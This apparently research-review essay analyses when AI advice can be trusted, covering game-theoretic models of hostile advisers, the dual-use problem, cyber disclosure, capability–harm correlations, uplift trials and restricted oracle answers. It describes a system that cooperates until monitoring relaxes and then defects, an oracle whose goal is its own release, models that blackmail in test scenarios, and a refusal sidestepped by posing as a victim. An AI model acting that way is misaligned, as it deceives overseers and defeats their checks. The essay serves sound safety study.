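The hospital's choice is also unusually simple, because the hospital either treats a patient or doesn't. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, an adviser tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The operator can't control what the adviser sees but may have information of their own. When an operator without such information chooses between two options, Dworczak and Smolin find that it is nearly always best to trust either every answer or none, and never to trust an adviser who is less than 50% likely to be truthful.

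For the hospital with 40% in need and a perfectly informed adviser, their formula requires a probability of truthfulness above 60%. This matches the table, where trusting the system breaks even at α = 0.4. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital can keep using the system up to α = 0.5 only because it can restrict the information the system receives.

A doctor with some evidence of their own can respond more gradually. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, the doctor examines a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and an AI system reports a probability of sickness from an X-ray. The doctor should take moderate reports at face value and replace extreme ones with the nearest acceptable value. If the system is 75% likely to be truthful, the acceptable range is 36% to 64%. If it is 99% likely to be truthful, the range is still only 8% to 92%, so the doctor should treat a report of 99.9% as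 if it were 92%. Near-certain reports are the most useful to a liar, so the doctor should act on them fully only if other evidence supports them.

When there are many possible answers, advice can be worth following even if the adviser is probably hostile. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) imagines a prize behind one of N doors and an oracle that knows which one. Following the oracle's advice beats guessing if the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, a blind guess wins only one time in ten, so a hostile oracle can't do much damage. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold can be as low as 1/N in general, although in some problems with many possible states it stays at 1/2. A patient for whom every known treatment has failed may similarly have little to lose from bad advice, whereas a patient who would recover without treatment has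 much more to lose.

### Repeated use

Fudenberg and Liang model a single round of decisions with no independent check on the answers. A real hospital would follow up its patients and would soon notice if a system kept choosing the wrong ones. But a system with longer-term aims might choose well until the hospital stopped checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a game-theory study that treats trust as reduced monitoring, includes a strategy that cooperates until its partner relaxes oversight and then defects. In that model, players who reduce their monitoring can still do well against such partners, but they play a long series of small games, so they can recover from one betrayal more easily than a hospital's patients could.

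An operator therefore learns from a trial period only if a hostile system might fail it. Suppose that α, the probability that the system is hostile, starts at 0.4, that an aligned system always passes the trial, and that this system passes. If a hostile system was also certain to pass, α is still 0.4 and the hospital should go on hedging. If a hostile system had an even chance of passing, α falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is low enough for the hospital to trust the system. Fudenberg and Liang point to a proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to give a system tasks without revealing which are tests and which are real. A hostile system would then have to behave well in the real tasks too, or risk failing a test.

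## Can advice help honest users without helping attackers?

An AI system built to avoid harm can still help the wrong person, because it often can't identify who is asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) report asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a co-worker unhappy, which it declined to give. They then wrote that they suspected a co-worker of wanting to make *them* unhappy, and asked which strategies to expect. This time the model listed patterns such as undermining someone in front of others, and gave examples such as publicly correcting them on small things. A bully can get the same list by posing as the victim.

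Mattsson and colleagues also asked the model for an answer that would help only a sincere person. It replied that "you can't make an answer that works only for sincere people" but that it could get close by writing from the target's point of view. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted manager. This advice is of little use to a bully, but the victim no longer learns what to watch for. The researchers then used game theory to find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid this loss.

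### What a defender's plan tells an attacker

Suppose an owner has 3 million dollars in a vault and 1 million in a shop, but only one guard. Each night a thief attacks one of the two and takes everything there if the guard is at the other. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. The owner's best plan is to choose the guard's post at random each night, with a 75% chance of choosing the vault. An attack on either place then costs the owner 0.75 million dollars on average. With any other plan, a thief who knew the plan could take more on average.

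The thief can work out his own best plan from the owner's. He needs to attack the vault with the probability q that makes the guard's two posts equally good for the owner. The owner loses 1 − q on average if the guard is at the vault and 3q if the guard is at the shop, and setting these equal gives q = 1/4. The thief could have solved this two-building problem alone, but with thousands of buildings, the hard part is finding which posts and targets belong in the best plans, and the owner's plan reveals that.

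Mattsson and colleagues prove this for a broad class of games. Let A be the table of the defender's payoffs, p the probabilities with which she picks its rows and q those with which the attacker picks its columns. Her best strategy achieves the first of these two equal values, and his achieves the second:

max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq = v.

The proof covers *generic* games, in which no mixture of k options leaves the opponent with more than k replies tied for best. Almost every zero-sum game is generic. If the defender's best strategy uses k rows, the attacker has exactly k replies tied for best. His best probabilities for those replies, together with v, are the only solution to k + 1 linear equations, which require each of her k rows to yield v and his probabilities to add up to 1.

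It follows that three things cannot all hold:

- In every generic zero-sum game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one such game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- Both receive the same advice, along with everything they need to understand it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem that the defender can. He can therefore use public advice to find her best strategy, and then use that to find his own. The theorem also assumes that he can solve any problem in DET, the class of problems that reduce to computing the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers, which includes solving the k + 1 equations. Finding a best strategy from scratch is at least as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. Computer scientists believe, but have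 not proved, that some problems in P lie outside DET. If the two classes were the same, the attacker would need no advice. If he does need it, any two of the three conditions can hold together, because the adviser can tell only the defender, tell everyone or say nothing.

An attacker who can solve huge systems of equations but not other problems in P is rather artificial, since ordinary computers handle both. Mattsson and colleagues give a second example with a more realistic obstacle. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker sends a force half as strong as all the guards together against one of them. The stronger side wins. A tie is settled by a coin toss at the left target and goes to the defender at the right. An even split is possible with guards of strength 1, 2 and 3, but not with 1, 2 and 5. Fifty guards can be divided in more than a quadrillion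 ways, and no known method finds an even split quickly in every case. The attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time if an even split exists, and half the time otherwise. The defender's best plan uses an even split whenever there is one, so an attacker who sees the plan learns whether one exists, which he couldn't work out himself.

However, the theorem concerns what attackers can work out, not how much damage they do. An owner who follows the best plan loses 0.75 million on average even if the thief has read it. The thief's knowledge of the plan leaves her worse off only if the thief would otherwise have made a mistake, such as always attacking the vault while the guard stood there. The advice also makes the thief more dangerous to other owners, who may never have seen it.

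### Telling only part of the truth

In their other games, Mattsson and colleagues assume that the players lack information rather than computing power. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places. The defender and the attacker each search one place. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

Without advice, the defender and the attacker each get half the treasure on average. If an AI system tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it, while the attacker guesses right half the time. She gets all of it when the attacker guesses wrong and half when the attacker guesses right, for an average of three quarters. If the system tells both, they share the treasure and she is back to half. No public hint can raise her average above half, because it helps both players equally.

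In another game, public advice works if the adviser leaves out some information. The world is in one of four equally likely states. The defender picks the top or bottom row of a table, and the attacker picks the left or right column. In states A and B only the defender's choice matters, and in states C and D only the attacker's does.

| State | The defender gets 1 if | No advice | State always public | Only A and B public |
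|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | she picks the bottom row | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | she picks the top row | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | he picks the right column | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | he picks the left column | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the adviser gives the same message in C and D, the attacker learns only that the state is one of the two. This doesn't help him, because the two states call for opposite moves. The defender does as well as she would with private advice.

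The recent cryptography disclosure, in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses but withheld their methods, closely resembles this game. A company can replace its cryptography without knowing how to break the old kind, but an attacker needs the method. The two developers now plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Attackers did learn from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find, which is more than they learn from the uninformative message in the game.

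An adviser can't always find such a split. Mattsson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the public disclosure that best helps the defender is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

### When a helpful adviser makes things worse

A competent adviser on the defender's side can leave her worse off in games that aren't zero-sum. One such game has two equally likely states, and the defender can guess the state or decline to guess. The attacker chooses L or R without seeing what she does. The table gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

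| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, the defender finds guessing too risky, so she declines. The attacker knows this and chooses R, which gives the defender 3. If an AI system privately tells her the state, she guesses, because guessing correctly earns her one point more than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and chooses L, which gives the defender 2. She would be better off if she could commit to ignoring the system, but the attacker has no reason to believe her promise.

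Bostrom (*Information Hazards*, 2011) calls this kind of danger a commitment hazard, the risk that knowing something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't reliably swerve at the last moment, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

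The second game has a public adviser, a system that can publish proof that the defender is strong. She is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without the system, he expects 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so he launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the system, if she is strong, it publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. If she is weak, it publishes nothing, which the attacker takes as a sign of weakness. He launches a major attack and she gets −10. Her average is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. A public seal for firms with good computer security could have the same effect, because it would show thieves which firms lack one.

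In both games, the defender would keep her original payoff if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing. This is a reason for developers to set some rules beforehand instead of letting a model decide case by case what would help. But Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such games exist. They chose the payoffs to produce the effect, and the proofs don't show how often real conflicts work this way.

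### Which condition to give up

Since the three conditions of the theorem conflict, a developer has to choose which one to relax.

The developer can try to learn who is asking, for example through vetted access. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that a model could also put follow-up questions to the supposed victim of a cruel colleague, such as what had happened and how it felt. The treasure game shows how much this could achieve. If a share x of defenders and a share y of attackers get the advice, the defender's average payoff is

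1/2 + (x − y)/4.

A screen that lets through 90% of defenders and 20% of attackers gives her 0.675. If attackers learn to pass as victims and 90% of them also get through, she is back to 1/2. Mattsson and colleagues expect attackers to invent experiences, or to behave well for several rounds, whenever the advice is worth the effort.

The developer can also make the advice less exact. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how language models handle security requests, distinguishes between explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing a working attack. A model that stopped at the explanation would help an attacker less, but a firm's engineer would also lose a convenient way to test the repair. Vague advice can also hurt the defender if attackers can read it. If the owner of the vault is told "about 70%" instead of 75%, and the thief knows that she will follow the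 advice, he always attacks the vault and takes 0.9 million on average instead of 0.75 million. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid vagueness, because they train their models to satisfy requests and customers can switch to a competitor.

The remaining choice is to answer everyone and accept that attackers will benefit. This is reasonable if defenders can do more with the answer than attackers can, which depends on the subject.

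### When shared knowledge favours defence

An answer can help attackers even if it contains no secrets. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough for someone who can work out the details. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. He also describes attention hazards, in which someone points to a particularly dangerous possibility among many that are already public.

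AI makes such hints more valuable because an attacker can have it do the remaining work. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, well before the public fix was available. Bostrom thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, or sometimes to provide more information, rather than to keep information secret. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

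Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publication reduces misuse on balance. Attackers gain little from knowledge that they would have found anyway or can't apply, so publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if an effective remedy exists and can spread easily.

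By this standard, software flaws are among the best things to publish, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and updates then reach users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is worse still, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons. Many misuses of AI exploit useful social habits, which are also hard to change. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A person targeted by a cruel colleague has no repair to install either. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant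 share of cases.

Even for software, the advantage of openness has since shrunk, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent repairs to the Firefox browser and 8 of 21 repairs to the core of Windows into working attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 has also built attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for disclosing flaws now depends much more on how fast users update.

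*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race. Defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw, or work it out from the repair, and write an attack. If both sides always have the same AI model, moving from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the much stronger Mythos Preview raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and barely changes the defenders' losses. If defenders get Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers do, their losses fall by about a quarter, so the gap between the two sides is what helps them, as in the treasure game.

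The 24-week figure is only a rough guide. Five simulated experts, all run on one language model, estimated the success rates, and Landolt and colleagues had to assume a penalty for delay. When they varied the estimated rates, a head start was still the best option in 80 to 95% of the runs. A developer can't extend the head start indefinitely, because open models catch up. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the best open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

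Some evidence suggests that defenders use such a head start well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. In a comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the extra disclosures do not seem to have led to more attacks.

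Outside researchers, who didn't have the model, moved their search to other companies' software, which may have helped those companies too. But Anthropic chose the firms, and Mosk can't observe whether users installed the repairs. The firms also received the model privately, so the result doesn't show that giving the model to everyone would have been as safe.

### What zero-sum, one-shot games leave out

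Many questions involve no attacker. When a hospital asks which drug suits a patient, the answer helps the hospital and harms no one, and the theorem gives no reason to withhold it. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because help and harm have precise definitions there, but they don't think most real interactions are zero-sum.

Real attacks also take work, so a real thief may give up if the loot isn't worth the effort, whereas a thief in a zero-sum game attacks whenever there is anything to take. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), there are already more software flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, advice that saves attackers work can do more damage than advice that reveals one more flaw.

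There is also usually more than one defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes private spending on security as partly a zero-sum contest, because attackers can turn from a well-protected firm to another. Shared warning signals benefit all the firms, since no single organisation sees enough to recognise a campaign against many. An AI system that helped firms pool their warnings could therefore make defenders safer as a group. A model with only one defender can't represent this benefit.

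In a single round, the adviser also learns nothing about the person asking. Over many rounds, it could compare a user's requests and notice, for example, that a supposed victim of bullying keeps asking about new victims. The attacker can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts. Longer interactions can also make it harder to tell the attacker from the defender. Mattsson and colleagues imagine advice so good that the defender can use it to sabotage the attacker, and ask which of the two the system should help next.

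## Do usefulness and potential for harm rise together in real systems?

Researchers can separately measure what an AI system can do, what it tends to do when asked, and what people achieve with its help. Ordinary and dangerous abilities clearly rise together. A system's tendency to refuse, mislead or guess has no consistent relation to its ability. Very few studies have measured the harm people can do with a system's help.

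Most of the studies compare models by *rank correlation*, which measures how closely the models' order on one score matches their order on another. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Ability

Image generators show the highest correlations between usefulness and potential for harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them the same 669 harmful requests, including forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. Three AI judges scored each image from 1 to 5 for how closely it followed the request, how fully it realised the harmful content and how usable it was for the harmful purpose. Scores for following the request had a rank correlation of 0.96 with scores for harmful content and 0.95 with scores for usability. OpenAI's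 GPT Image 2 followed requests best and made the most usable harmful images, although it also refused most often. On a sample of 300 images, the judges' scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

The study is weaker evidence about usefulness than these figures suggest, because Zhu and colleagues measured how well the generators followed instructions on the harmful requests themselves. A generator that draws a forged record exactly as requested has, almost by definition, produced a usable forgery. A stricter test would score the generators on harmless requests, such as wedding invitations and wiring diagrams, and check whether those scores predict the quality of their forgeries. They probably would, because the quality of text and layout was among the features most closely linked to harm, and legitimate posters need legible text as much as forged ones do.

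Studies of language models separate the two abilities better. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, in part on how well they could find the mistake that would make a biological laboratory procedure fail. This skill helps a vaccine researcher and could help someone making a weapon. The four models that scored highest on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were also the four best at finding the mistakes. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of them, compared with 38.4% for human experts and 2.3% for the lowest-scoring model, a small one from Meta. Shanghai AI Lab counts errors on this test as safety, so a model that got every answer wrong would get a perfect safety score.

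Models that know more ordinary science also tend to know more dangerous science. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Scores rose within every model family, with one exception in biology. About 8% of the questions (304) concerned specific hazards, and the rest were mostly the ordinary science that a beginner would need first. The models' ranking on those 304 questions correlated at 0.93 with their ranking on the full set, though this figure is slightly inflated because the full set includes the 304.

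Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested models' outputs rather than their knowledge. They asked 32 models to design proteins that would act like known toxins, then ran the answers through programs that estimate whether a sequence is a plausible protein and whether it is toxic. Depending on the model, 0% to 50.7% of requests led to a sequence that passed every check. Models that more often produced a sequence of acceptable length also tended to have a higher pass rate (rank correlation 0.82). Part of this correlation is built in, because a sequence must be of acceptable length to pass. Passing doesn't show that anyone could make the protein or that it would harm a person.

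In computer security, the same model has been measured on both attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, whose software Anthropic's early-access programme was meant to help secure, was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may be due to money rather than ability, since the programme offered up to 100 million dollars in free use of the model. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

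Attack skills are also improving quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a security task a model can complete four times out of five, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the best models can do.

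These results fit a broader pattern in which models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between those from different categories. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything. The pattern makes it likely that a model that improves at programming and science will also improve at dangerous tasks, but it doesn't show that one improvement requires the other.

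### Tendency

A model that knows how to do something dangerous may still refuse to explain it. Shanghai AI Lab compared the models' hazardous biological knowledge with how often they refused dangerous requests, and concluded that the two may be independent. The table shows some of the results. If a model could reason step by step before answering, the lab tested it with that reasoning switched on and off.

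| Model | Correct answers on hazardous biology | Refusals of dangerous biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 87.1% | 95.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 86.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 83.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 82.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 74.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same level of knowledge, but Claude refuses nearly all requests and DeepSeek refuses very few. Reasoning made Claude refuse more often and Qwen less often, but barely changed either model's knowledge.

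Shanghai AI Lab also gives each model an overall safety score for hazardous biology, and the most capable models often score lower. But half of that score comes from giving wrong answers to questions about hazards, so a model can score higher because it lacks knowledge. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, had already shown the reverse problem, that apparent progress on safety tests can partly reflect greater general ability.

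Jin and colleagues tested refusal under pressure by having an AI system push each model towards dangerous answers over five rounds of conversation. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek scored 60.2. Much of this difference seems to come from a filter outside the model, because about two-thirds of Claude's replies arrived empty and the researchers counted these as refusals. In conversations without any empty replies, Claude scored 69.4. Knowledge and resistance had a correlation of 0.56, so the models that knew more resisted somewhat better, but with only 12 models this could be due to chance.

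*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Among the first seven models tested, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by AI agents seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a reason for caution about Jin and colleagues' 12 models and, to a lesser extent, about the 11 image generators, although correlations as high as 0.95 are much less likely to occur by chance.

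The evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models behave better or worse when no user is malicious. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability, as rated by users, and their tendency to behave safely. In Wang and colleagues' study of 21 models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several other benchmarks have found more misbehaviour in more capable models, but it did not check those results.

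### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model can also do harm by guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, designed for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. The firm reports how many questions a model gets right and, separately, its "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

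Among leading models in autumn 2026, this rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Very small models can also have low rates. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B at 8%, and it listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1% on an earlier version of its leaderboard. Guessing is therefore only loosely related to ability and depends heavily on how developers train a model to handle gaps in its knowledge.

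The two figures together determine how many wrong answers an operator receives:

share of wrong answers = (1 − share of right answers) × guessing rate.

Suppose one model gets 80% of a hospital's questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another gets 50% right and guesses on 4% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the first gives 80 right answers and about 12 wrong ones, and the second gives 50 right and 2 wrong. If the doctors act on every answer, the hospital should choose the second model when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The first model is more useful here and also makes more errors, but only because it guesses more often. At the second model's guessing rate, it would give fewer than one wrong answer in 100.

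### Influence on people

The persuasion experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues showed that the same model can move people towards both true and false beliefs. In a larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a model more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims.

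Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Such a model is more useful to a campaign that only wants votes, but it gives voters more false information. Developers could therefore increase this kind of harm without making a model more capable in general.

Google DeepMind has tested AI's influence on people's behavior as well as their beliefs. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made simulated investments in some studies and chose between dietary supplements in others. The researchers told the model to manipulate people in some conversations but not in others, then counted its manipulative tactics and measured its success. The model used the most manipulative tactics when told to, and it was least effective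 on health. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, which counts against treating manipulation as a single ability that rises with a model's other abilities. King gives no effect sizes, though, so the summary can't show how much harm such a model could do.

### Uplift

Tests of models alone can't measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have only ordinary tools such as search engines, people who also have the model, and the model working alone. They measure uplift as a ratio:

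U = performance with the model / performance without it.

If 1% of novices can complete a dangerous task unaided and 5% can with a model, U is 5. If the shares are 50% and 54%, the increase is still four percentage points, but U is only 1.08. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new threat.

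The most realistic published trial in biology found no significant benefit from AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet on tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

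Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The novices with AI models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should claim safety only if they can show the effect lies within limits set in advance, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

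The trial also gives reason not to infer uplift from written tests. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found that the best models were already better than experts at spotting mistakes in written laboratory procedures, but models of the same generation made no clear difference to novices doing the laboratory work themselves. Even when a model can answer correctly, a person must still ask the right question, understand the answer and carry it out.

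This obstacle may matter less with later models. SecureBio, which tracks AI performance on biological tasks relevant to security, reports that the leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. A better model could notice a novice's mistake sooner or explain a step more clearly. If stronger models help at least as much as weaker ones, the 2025 result suggests a minimum for how much later models can help a novice. Safeguards could still reduce the help a particular user gets.

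Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how uplift has varied with those scores in earlier trials. Researchers would run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the estimate was worryingly high. But this method needs trials of several models with different abilities, because a single trial of mid-2025 models can't show how quickly uplift grows as scores rise.

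Even a good trial measures what people could do, not how much harm to expect. In computer security, Mosk's study of Mythos Preview covers a period when attackers did not have the model. The model's effect on defenders is therefore much better measured than the effect it would have had on crime if it had been available to everyone.

### Why a correlation does not fix one model's trade-off

Of the links between usefulness and harm, the one between ordinary and dangerous abilities is the best measured. It is still largely an inference that greater dangerous ability leads to more harm in the world, because that depends on the model's tendencies, its safeguards and the people who use it. Even the measured link only describes differences between models, while a developer needs to know how changing one model's training or safeguards would affect its benefits and harms.

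Quan and colleagues' results suggest that refusals can help, even though how often a model refused had almost no correlation (−0.05) across their 32 models with how often it produced a sequence that passed the checks. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all produced such sequences at most 1.1% of the time. Among the other 27, the models that refused more often produced more of them, probably because they were also better at biology. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced passing sequences about 24% of the time.

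For a single model, the effect of refusing is easier to see:

share of passing sequences = (1 − refusal rate) × share that pass when the model complies.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 6.7% of requests and had the highest share of passing sequences, 50.7%. When it complied, about 54% of its answers passed, so if it had refused 98% of the same requests at random, its share would have dropped to about 1% without any change in its knowledge of biology. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 97.5% of requests and produced passing sequences 0.3% of the time, while the later GPT-5.2 refused far fewer and reached 24.1%.

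More refusals would reduce expected harm from Gemini 3 Flash but not its potential for harm. The calculation also leaves out how many legitimate protein designers the model would refuse to help. To find the trade-off for one model, researchers have to change that model and measure what honest and malicious users can still do with it.

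## What is lost when a system may give only limited answers?

An operator who doesn't trust a system can restrict its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's early advice, in a 2012 article on oracles, was to ask narrow questions, prefer solutions that people can reverse, accept only yes or no as an answer, and reset the system after each answer. Each of these rules makes the system somewhat less useful.

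A narrow question, such as which of two drugs suits a patient, leaves little room for a harmful answer, but only someone who already knows the options can ask it. A hospital that prefers reversible solutions will choose tablets over an operation, because a patient can stop taking tablets. This limits the harm to what happens before the doctors notice, so it protects poorly against slow damage. Patients who would have done better with the operation also lose out. A system that has been reset can't pursue a plan that depends on remembering earlier conversations, but it also can't learn from how its last advice turned out, and the doctor has to explain the case again.

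Even a system limited to yes/no answers can provide detailed information, because the people asking can remember the answers and combine them. A series of n answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten answers can pick out one drug in 1,024 and twenty can pick out one in more than a million. A hospital that asks enough yes/no questions can therefore learn as much as it would from a long answer, and that information can be as useful and as dangerous.

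Allowing "undetermined" as a third answer still lets the system influence which drugs are pursued. If the doctors drop every drug that gets this answer, it has the same effect as "no". A deliberately false "undetermined" is also harder to detect, because later events can show that a yes or no was wrong but rarely show that the system could have given a definite answer.

### Choosing from an approved list

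In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a short-answer design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the system is far more intelligent than people, that its main goal is to be released, and that at least one answer it could give would lead to its release. The operator therefore lets it choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. One way to build the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

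Suppose the operator trusts messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The operator might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Together, though, they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has judged the 10-bit messages safe. If neither oracle gets its reward until the whole answer has been tried, both could gain from a dangerous combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the operator can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the next.

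For example, in a search among 1,024 compounds, the first oracle could use five bits to name one of 32 chemical families, each with 32 members. The laboratory would then have to confirm that this was the right family before anyone asked which member to use. If it can't confirm the family, it can stop there and test the members itself, which would take up to 32 tests instead of the one needed after a ten-bit answer.

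A short list sacrifices little usefulness when a problem has many decent solutions, but a lot when it has one rare solution and nobody knows how to narrow the search. In the earlier example with m plans, an honest system choosing among 32 plans finds one worth 94 on average, and 1,024 plans would raise that only to 99.8. But if a single compound in 1,024 cures a disease, a random list of 32 has about a 3% chance of including it.

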